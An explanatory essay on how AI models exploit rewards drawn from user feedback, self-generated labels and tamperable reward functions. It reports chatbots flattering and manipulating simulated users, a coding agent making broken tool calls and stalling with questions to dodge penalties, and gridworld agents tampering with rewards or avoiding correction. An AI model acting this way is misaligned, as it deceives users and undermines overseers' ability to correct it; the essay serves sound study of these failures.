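The judge recognised most of the harmful therapy conversations, and by the end it was rejecting almost all of them. The model still learned from the few that remained. Among answers mild enough to pass, the slightly more indulgent ones got better ratings, and the model extrapolated from them to the extreme behaviour the judge was rejecting. The blog post concludes more generally that removing every harmful example from training data may not be enough if people consistently prefer the more harmful of two acceptable answers.

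In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but was slightly worried about the subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a short film or a trailer. The judge often let such answers through, although its input showed that the booking tool had failed and its instructions said that hiding an error is deceptive.

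In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about these experiments, Carroll compares such repairs to whack-a-mole. Developers remove one form of manipulation, but the incentive remains and produces another that is harder to detect. The filter adds a judgement independent of the users, but uses it only to decide which conversations stay in the data. The users' ratings still determine which of those count as good. A more promising approach would let the independent judge rank the acceptable answers too, although the model might then learn to exploit the judge.

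### Whether real users would rate like this

One objection is that real users don't behave like these simulated ones. In the simulations, the booking tool always failed, people who followed risky advice usually enjoyed the result, and susceptible users in therapy conversations always rewarded approval. In most settings, the model being trained also played the user, so it may have learned to exploit quirks that people don't have.

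Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. The 2% result means that training could go wrong even if most users rated sensibly. The researchers give several reasons to expect that some people will reward harmful answers. People like to hear that they are right, often rate an answer before its consequences appear, and can't always see what the chatbot did, as in the booking setting. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose. A study by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors found that models trained on feedback from real human raters learned to mislead those raters about whether answers were correct.

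This reply convincingly makes training on unfiltered user ratings look unsafe, but it gives little indication of how much harm a real product would cause. That depends on how consistent susceptible users' ratings are, how easily a model can recognise those users, and how much weight ratings get relative to other rewards. In the experiments, ratings were the only reward unless the researchers added safety data. OpenAI's model became sycophantic even though the company used several other signals, but OpenAI's account mentions nothing as extreme as recommending methamphetamine.

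Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This fits their results but is weak evidence, because those platforms offer companionship, which may attract more vulnerable people and more intimate conversations whatever the training method.

### Pleasing users and changing them

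A chatbot can get better ratings by giving users what they already reward, or by changing users so that they reward something else. Williams and colleagues mostly saw the first. They call it "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which they think suggests a deeper or more lasting change in the user. In therapy talk and politics, the model exploited users' existing taste for approval. When it lied about a booking, it gave the user false information but didn't change what the user wanted.

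The advice setting comes closer to changing the user. People arrived unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model persuaded more of them to do it. Those who did had a good time and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The filtered booking model also changed what its users wanted, by making them less keen on the ticket. So the filter replaced a lie that users would eventually have discovered with an influence they might never notice.

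Scoring a chatbot by the preferences that users had at the start would remove the reward for changing them. But it would do nothing for a user who wanted flattery from the beginning, since the chatbot could please that user without changing anything. Fixing that problem requires a better standard, not just one that the chatbot can't influence.

Pleasing people for long enough may change them. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people more dependent, more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. If more confident people enjoy agreement more, flattering users would gradually lead them to reward flattery more. Neither the experiments with simulated ratings nor OpenAI's account tests whether this happens.

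### Heart emojis at Meta

Meta has published the most detailed account of training a chatbot on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They chose it partly because it was associated with continued use. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of the answers they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the figure was 5%.

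Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart. Han and colleagues took a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart. An answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most people who like an answer don't react to it. Hearts were most common in conversations about personal bonds with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

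They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% |
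| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% |

If the baseline got hearts on the usual 0.1% of answers, a 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 answers instead of 10. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and both new versions scored lower on safety than the baseline. Han and colleagues prefer the moderate version, which lost little helpfulness. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone.

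When training rewarded hearts too strongly, the model also repeatedly ended its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often send a heart as they leave, so saying goodbye probably prompted them to send one without making the conversation any better.

The reward model had another bias, similar to OpenAI's problem. It sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people rarely send hearts when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing unsafe examples from its training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues left most of them in and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. That can work as long as the safety reward keeps enough weight. OpenAI believes its April update upset this balance.

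The reward model stays fixed during a training run, so the chatbot can exploit its mistakes but can't change it. But if developers later train a new reward model on users' reactions to the new chatbot, the chatbot's effects on those users will influence how the next version is scored.

Han and colleagues suggest using the same reward model to decide which new versions to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, and a model trained to raise a score is the most likely to exploit its flaws. Even if the scores predicted hearts perfectly, developers who relied on them would approve a chatbot that earned hearts through flattery. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the score mainly captures a positive tone, and say developers should combine it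 with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Those checks would have to be able to block a release that users love, as OpenAI now says its own must.

### Rewarding long-term satisfaction instead

In its first post about the April update, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change could reduce flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. For example, someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may approve of the advice that evening but not a month later.

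As with YouTube's longer horizons, the change could also reward slower kinds of influence. A user who depends on a chatbot will keep returning and may sincerely report being satisfied. Long-term signals are also difficult to use. Han and colleagues found that retention was much harder to predict from individual answers than hearts were, so developers may instead use a quick reaction that correlates with retention, as Meta did when it chose the heart.

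## A coding assistant retrained every few hours on its users' reactions

At Meta, the chatbot's effects on its users could influence only a later round of training. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shortened the gap between rounds to a few hours. It gives programmers a version of its model, turns their reactions into rewards, retrains the model and releases the new version the same day.

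### Code completion with an option to stay silent

Cursor first did this with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gave a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

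0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore does best to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main change was that they had fewer to reject.

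Here, the designers wanted the model to have a way of avoiding a penalty. Cursor's next model found two that they didn't want.

### A new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described an extra stage of reinforcement learning (RL) on live use. Their reason was that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Each cycle has five steps:

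1. Cursor serves the current version and records how users respond.
2. It turns billions of tokens (the units of text a model processes) from these interactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to increase those rewards.
4. It tests the new version, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, it releases the new version.

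The whole cycle takes about five hours. The speed helps because this kind of training works best on data from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two also depend on what users notice and report, and a programmer who gives up on Composer, for example, sends no dissatisfied follow-up.

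### Broken calls on hard tasks

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a format that the editor can carry out. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a dropped example counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, a genuine attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so breaking the call pays on any task that the model expects to fail more often than not. Cursor's fix was to count broken calls as negative examples:

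| Chance of success | Genuine attempt | Broken call, if dropped | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

With the fix, the expected reward for a genuine attempt is 2p higher than for a broken call, so breaking the call never helps. Cursor hasn't published its real rewards, but the calculation works for any values. If success earns a reward of a and failure a penalty of b, avoiding the attempt gives a higher expected reward when p is below b/(a + b). For Tab, this threshold is the intended 25%.

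The model influenced selection, as the police forecasts did, but here training rewarded it for doing so. The reward came from the same example as the broken call, so making the model myopic would not have hidden the incentive.

Many training methods subtract an average reward from each score, so that only better-than-average behaviour becomes more common. Under these methods, dropping an example has the same effect as giving it an average score, not a 0. If the model succeeds on 70% of the tasks that count, it does better on average by breaking the call on any task where its chance of success is below 70%.

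*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar loophole. The Skywork team trained a reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. Answers that ran over the limit were cut off before they reached a conclusion, and the team tried leaving them out of training. Accuracy among the finished answers rose, but the share of unfinished answers grew steadily and overall accuracy fell. The team called this "a form of reward hacking". In another version, unfinished answers didn't directly change the model but still counted as failures in the average. The results fell between those of leaving unfinished answers out and those of treating them fully as failures, which is what the team's final recipe did.

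Leaving out some examples can still be useful. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, wanted coding models to write longer answers. When they dropped every answer that hit the length limit, answers quickly grew longer, but performance rose and then fell sharply. They got better final results by dropping only a random share of the overlong answers that weren't wrong or repetitive. Cursor kept overlong attempts in Composer 2's simulated training; dropping them had shown no benefit in small trials, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

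### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to avoid risky edits never reversed. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply.

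The calculation for broken calls implies that the fall in edits should stop once the remaining edits are more likely to succeed than fail. Cursor doesn't explain the quirk, but subtracting an average could remove that stopping point. Suppose the edits' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and training compares each edit with the average edit. The average chance is 50%, so the model learns to ask a question instead of making any edit with a lower chance. The remaining edits average 75%, so an edit with a 60% chance is now below average. Once the model also stops making edits below 75%, the average rises to 87.5%, and the model keeps limiting itself to safer edits.

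Avoiding risky edits by asking questions can look like progress. In an invented example, Composer gets 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and users keep 90% of its easy edits and 40% of its risky ones. If it attempts everything, users keep 80 of 100 edits. If it responds to every risky request with a question instead of an edit, users keep 72 of 80. The share of edits that users keep rises from 80% to 90%, but they get eight fewer useful edits.

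Questions are harder to score than broken calls because some of them are useful. If every question counted as a failure, Composer would have no reason to ask one even when it had little idea what the user wanted. With a smaller fixed penalty of 0.5, Composer would score better by asking only when its chance of success was below 25%, but the penalty would be the same for useful questions and stalling ones.

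It might be better to score the finished task after the user replies and subtract a small penalty for the interruption. With a penalty of 0.2, asking would improve the expected score only if the reply raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Cursor says only that it changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including the way Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards, but they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and are less forgiving. In their view, each attempted exploit then serves as a bug report. They also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

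That condition is the weak point, because an exploit is a case where the reward doesn't capture what users want. Users were presumably unhappy when a broken call left their task undone, but Cursor was discarding the examples that could have recorded this. Cursor found the excessive questions through monitoring and doesn't say how it noticed the broken calls. Neither case shows that users' reactions alone would have corrected the model.

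Programmers have an advantage over many chatbot users because they can run the code and see whether it works. But they may not notice a security flaw for months, and until then the edit counts as one they kept. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so the reward can reflect only the problems that users find quickly.

Frequent releases could also hide a gradual decline. Suppose Cursor's tests allowed the editing rate to fall by 1% from one version to the next. With nearly five versions a day and a 1% fall each time, the rate would drop by more than three-quarters in a month without any version failing the tests. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

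Developers can also catch cheating without real users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, the model found a leftover cache and used it to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor discovered such tricks with AI monitoring tools.

There is better evidence for treating exploits as bug reports. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, trained a small model on 256 coding projects with flawed automatic tests. When a detector flagged an exploit, their system let that attempt keep its reward but repaired the test for later rounds. They compared this with penalising or dropping the attempts that the same detector flagged:

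| Response to a flagged attempt | Share of training attempts that cheated | New tasks solved honestly within eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalise it | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Drop it | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the test | 0.06% | 46.7% |

All three responses nearly eliminated cheating, but the model solved new tasks best when the tests were repaired. Dropping the flagged attempts worked here because they would otherwise have earned full marks. Dropping Cursor's broken calls removed a penalty instead of a reward, because those calls would have counted as failures.

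The method depends on noticing the exploit, and on noticing it early enough. On projects with too few test cases, the model found shortcuts that the detector's original checks missed, so Lu and colleagues had to add another check. When they began repairs on a model that had already learned to cheat, it stopped cheating in training within two steps, but it still cheated in 86% of its attempts at new tasks with unrepaired tests. A fix prompted by a user's bug report may therefore come too late to undo what the model has learned, even if Cursor makes it within hours.

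### Longer tasks and slower feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and hear from users only every few hours. Feedback will then be clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But individual mistakes may be harder to correct. In a task with hundreds of tool calls, one broken call barely affects the final reward, so counting it as a failure may no longer be enough.

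For Composer 2.5, Cursor dealt with this by inserting a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool. Training then moves the model towards the choice it makes with the hint, even when the hint is absent, and changes only that step. This method doesn't depend on a user's reaction, but somebody first has to identify the behaviour as a mistake.

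Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These versions could suit each team's way of working, but they could also learn which teams rarely check their code. Averages across all customers might not reveal the problem, as with the chatbots that targeted a few susceptible users.

It is unclear whether Cursor still retrains a model every few hours. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product had become Grok Build by the end of November. Its newer models still learn from users, but the published accounts describe a different process. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, reports training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions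 with code and agents, and reinforcement learning on specially constructed problems. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run weighted towards problems that take many hours. Neither account includes real-time RL.

The July post also discloses that Grok 4.5 had an advantage on CursorBench because Cursor had accidentally trained it on an earlier copy of the company's code. CursorBench was one of the tests that each new version of Composer had to pass before release, so a similar accident with Composer could have allowed a worse version to be released.

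## A model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer

Composer's reward comes partly from its users, but a language model can also train without an outside judge or a supplied solution. The model answers the same mathematics question many times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Each attempt that matches this answer earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Researchers can also train the same model on the same questions using known solutions, to directly compare a signal the model can shift with one it can't.

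### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model makes eight attempts:

| The eight answers | Average reward, checked against the solution | Average reward, matched to the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 12 five times; 15, 20 and 31 once each | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 15 four times; 12 twice; 20 and 31 once each | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 12 eight times | 1 | 1 |
| 15 eight times | 0 | 1 |

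The two rewards are identical unless the majority answer is wrong, in which case the majority reward gives credit for the wrong answer. Eight identical answers earn full marks whether or not they are right, so a model that answered "1" to every question would get a perfect score.

According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority answer can be wrong because the answer the model is most likely to give is wrong, or because a small sample may happen to favour a different one.

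Accuracy can still rise at first. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse the training for a single question. If p is the majority answer's share of the attempts, a full update would change it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the previous model. Actual updates go only part of the way. They prove that the share approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and every update increases its share.

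For example, a model might attempt each of 100 questions many times. On 60 of them, the correct answer is the most common and makes up half of the attempts. On the other 40, a wrong answer is the most common and only 20% of attempts are correct. A single attempt is then right 38% of the time. Once the model always gives the answer that was originally most common, a single attempt is right 60% of the time, because overall accuracy gains 30 points from the first group and loses 8 from the second. That 60% is the model's majority-vote accuracy before training.

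The training rewards an attempt for matching the majority answer, but gives it very little credit for helping to form that majority. Each update treats the majority answer as fixed, but the answer then shifts, as happens with defaults when a bank retrains its model on defaults it has influenced. If all eight attempts give the same answer, whatever that answer is, they receive identical rewards. Methods that subtract the average reward then have nothing to learn from, so the model stays at that answer.

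### Training with and without the solutions

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model made 32 attempts at each question, and they tested it on separate problems from recent American school competitions, AIME and AMC.

On two of the three training sets (12,000 problems from a collection called MATH and 919 older AIME problems), training on the majority answer did about as well as training on the solutions. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. There, majority training at first raised accuracy as fast as training on the solutions, but accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the solutions kept improving the model. The peak was 75% of the final performance from training on the solutions. On all three sets, peak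 accuracy with majority training was about double the model's original accuracy.

The majority reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered the sample questions with a few meaningless tokens followed by "1". Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to a collapse, as did training a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on DAPO.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more success with test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, it improved almost as much as a model trained on the same questions with their answers. The gains depended on what the model already knew. A smaller version gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but only 17 on the hardest.

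This version may be more stable because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. It also stayed stable on 32 problems chosen because the model's initial majority answer was wrong on almost all of them, and the model still improved on other tests. On the full set, the researchers tuned the training settings thoroughly, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

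### Rising above the original majority

Zuo and colleagues found that models can exceed their original majority-vote accuracy, although the example with 100 questions suggests that they can't. On AMC problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a single-attempt accuracy more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy.

They suggest that a wrong majority can still produce mostly correct rewards. If the model answers 15 twice and gives six other wrong answers once each, those six attempts correctly earn 0. On AIME 2024, the majority was initially right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. That 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the model was right only 12.9% of the time. Giving every attempt a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing.

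*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation. Each training step combines updates from many questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Wrong majority answers therefore do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because their effects cancel out.

To test this, they compared updates from majority answers with updates from correct answers on five models. The two pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. They then reversed 20% of the correct rewards and measured how closely the resulting update matched the original, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. Reversing rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing them by a shared rule, which took the reward from the longest correct answers and gave it to the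 shortest incorrect ones, reduced it to 0.29.

Improvement can therefore spread between questions. Of 66 hard test problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, although the model hadn't trained on them. Training on the solutions still worked better, raising majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% without them. These runs lasted only 26 steps, and the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

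### How one answer spreads to every question

Answering "1" to everything is an error that all questions share, so it doesn't cancel out. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models how such an error could take over. Each of N questions has two possible answers, and the model's preference on question i is zᵢ = uᵢ + λv. Here uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is a tendency common to all questions, and λ is how strongly the common tendency affects each one. On average, training changes the preference at the rate

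dzᵢ/dt = (η/N)·F(zᵢ) + ηλ²·⟨F⟩

where η is the learning rate, F is the push towards a question's current majority, and ⟨F⟩ is the average push across all questions. The part divided by N settles each question on its own majority answer, which takes longer when there are more questions. The part with λ² moves every question the same way and doesn't weaken as N grows.

If half the questions lean each way, the average push is zero. But a small imbalance grows while the questions are undecided, and a larger training set keeps them undecided for longer. Collapse begins at roughly

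N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F\*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is how strongly each question leans at the start, and F\* is the largest value of F. With three attempts per question, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the favoured answer. If δ and λ stay the same, questions that start at 70–30 can be about five times as numerous as questions that start at 60–40 before the model collapses.

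Ding tested this on a small network similar to a language model. Removing the common tendency prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory ranked training runs by risk, but its yes-or-no predictions were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. It offers a plausible explanation of why size matters, but it can't be used to calculate a safe number of questions for a large model.

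More evidence points to wrong majorities as the cause. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the majority became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply, and that leaving out the wrong majorities stabilised training. The final answer can also contradict the model's reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that correctly calculated a sum as 142, then gave 0 as its final answer.

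How soon this happens depends on the model. In He and colleagues' experiments, the share of correct rewards fell to nearly zero within 200 steps for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% throughout for a related model that had already learned to reason from examples. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that only one combination stayed stable under prolonged training, a mathematics model trained with majority voting on MATH.

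### Rewards for confidence and self-grading

Rewarding a model's confidence has the same weakness, because a model can be confident and wrong. He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, and all five eventually failed. Rewarding the product of an answer's token probabilities favoured very short answers, since every extra token lowers the product. Two rewards based on average uncertainty led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly under majority voting and the fourth confidence reward, self-certainty.

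Self-grading did better on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution and then judged whether it was correct. Grading accuracy fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit the grader, but it recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. The success rate of a model already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

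The grades may have stayed accurate, even though the model being trained did the grading, because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. The result may not carry over to tasks where checking is as hard as solving. Even on Countdown, a model without instruction training succeeded with only one of two grading prompts.

### A frozen copy as the judge

Taking the majority answers from an earlier copy of the model keeps the standard from moving. Shafayat and colleagues collected them from the original model before training began. This kept training stable on DAPO and gave performance comparable to what training on the moving majority had achieved.

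The drawback is that the judge doesn't improve with the model. Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise in which the judge is a slowly changing copy. At each step, it keeps at least 99% of its own weights and takes the rest from the model in training. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems and got these scores:

| Source of the answers | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | AMC | AIME 2024 |
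|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known solutions | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |
| Slowly changing copy | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Frozen copy | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Current model's majority | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |

The slowly changing copy beat the frozen one on all four tests, but the known solutions were clearly best on the three competition tests. The model can still influence a slowly changing judge, but with a delay. Training stayed stable for about 300 steps, which is too few to rule out a later collapse.

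Wilson and colleagues also found that the model learns less from old majority answers than from current ones. After 20 steps, the original model's majority answer was right on 33% of questions and the current model's on 35%. Yet the original model's answers produced only 63% of the useful part of an update based on the correct answers, compared with 98% for the current model's.

Freezing the judge can backfire when it gives a score instead of an answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes a model that quickly learned to exploit a frozen copy's confidence scores, while scores from the current model remained stable. Later studies, including He and colleagues', found that rewarding the current model's confidence also fails in longer training. The model can exploit a frozen list of answers only where those answers are wrong, but a frozen scorer has to rate any text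 the model produces, including text unlike anything it has rated before.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) separates the two problems in image generators that score their own pictures. When the judge shared the generator's weights, training also changed the judge, and making the judge change slowly reduced this effect by less than half. Freezing the judge eliminated the effect, but the generator still learned to exploit the judge's blind spots, and an external panel gave its pictures lower scores.

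### Stopping early and adding verified answers

A small number of problems with known solutions can help decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, to check the model's accuracy during training. Performance peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so stopping at the peak on this small set kept most of the gains. But it missed the further improvement that training on known solutions would have brought.

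They also trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, judging ease by how often the original model gave its most common answer, a measure that requires no solutions. The model didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and it did about as well as a model trained on the whole set with solutions. The majority reward quickly levelled off at around 0.9, leaving little more to learn from. They warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

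Another option is to correct the vote with an outside check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round until a tool checks the attempts and changes the result.

Developers can also mix some verified answers into the training. *TraPO* (2025) reports that training with solutions for only 10% of the problems worked nearly as well as full supervision. *DE-Venus* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult mathematics problems, and the best method with 10% of the solutions beat training with all of them. Some of its lead may be luck, since it was the best of seven methods.

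The verified answers have to take effect before the model collapses. A model that answers "1" to everything still gets full reward on the 90% of problems without verified answers. On the verified problems, its attempts usually all give the same wrong answer, so a method that compares them with each other has no better attempt to reinforce.

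## An agent that can change its own reward function

A model trained on its own majority answer can change the standard it is trained against only by changing its answers. An agent with access to the program that computes its reward could rewrite the standard directly. Everitt and colleagues study this in their paper on reward tampering, using a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

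The reward that the agent actually receives depends on two numbers stored in the grid itself:

reward = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

Each number is either 1 or −1 and flips when the agent stands on that number's square. If the agent passes a user, who stands on another square, the user sets the numbers to their intended values, 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designers made a mistake, so the agent starts with these values reversed.

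| Numbers in force | One diamond in the goal area | One rock | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (diamond 1, rock −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| At the start (diamond −1, rock 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After tampering (both 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that finds the best policy sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything.

### Tampering with the function and with its input

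The designers hoped the agent would affect its reward through the rocks and diamonds. But it can also affect its reward by changing the stored numbers, which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering. The term also covers walking around the user to keep a mistaken reward function, and interfering with the feedback people use to train one.

Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. The problem has been compared to experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. The rats became so addicted to pressing it that they forgot to eat and sleep.

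In another version of the grid, the reward function is correct and nothing can alter it, but its only input is the view from the agent's camera, which covers four squares. The agent can stick a small picture of a diamond on part of the lens by visiting a special square. It gets the most reward by covering the whole view with diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The path is now action → lens → observation → reward, and the agent is tampering with the function's input.

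Deciding whether an input has been corrupted takes some judgement, because a camera with a photograph in front of it still shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent has changed how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task, beyond the variation the designers intended. Turning the camera to look elsewhere does not count as corruption under this test.

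An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some incentive to keep the lens clear, because it needs to see where it is going. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes that incentive.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for function tampering in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite all of their own code. At time k, an ordinary agent plans to maximise

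Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where each future state Sₜ gets its score from the function in force at that time. Schmidhuber's agent instead maximises

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

so it scores every future state with the function it has now. It can't change Θₖ, which is already settled when it acts. In the grid, it gains nothing by setting both numbers to 1, because its present function still counts a diamond as −1.

This removes the direct path from later functions to reward, but a longer one remains: action → later function → later actions → rocks and diamonds → reward. If the user corrects the agent today, it will spend tomorrow collecting diamonds, which today's function scores badly. So the agent's response to correction depends on whether it takes this change in its later actions into account.

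| Agent | Best policy in the grid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | sets both numbers to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and plans for later changes to it | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and plans as if it will never change | passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will want to preserve their goals. That argument applies to the agent that plans for later changes. The agent in the last row plans on the false assumption that it will go on pursuing its present goal whatever happens, so it has no motive to resist correction or to seek it. In the grid, it gets corrected because the user happens to be in its path.

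An agent of this kind may undo its own work, pushing rocks into the goal area and then pushing them out after its reward function is corrected. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether this protection matters more than letting the user change the function.

Designers may make this choice without realising it. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best action will follow, may ignore later changes by default. Some versions of SARSA, a similar method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may plan for them by default.

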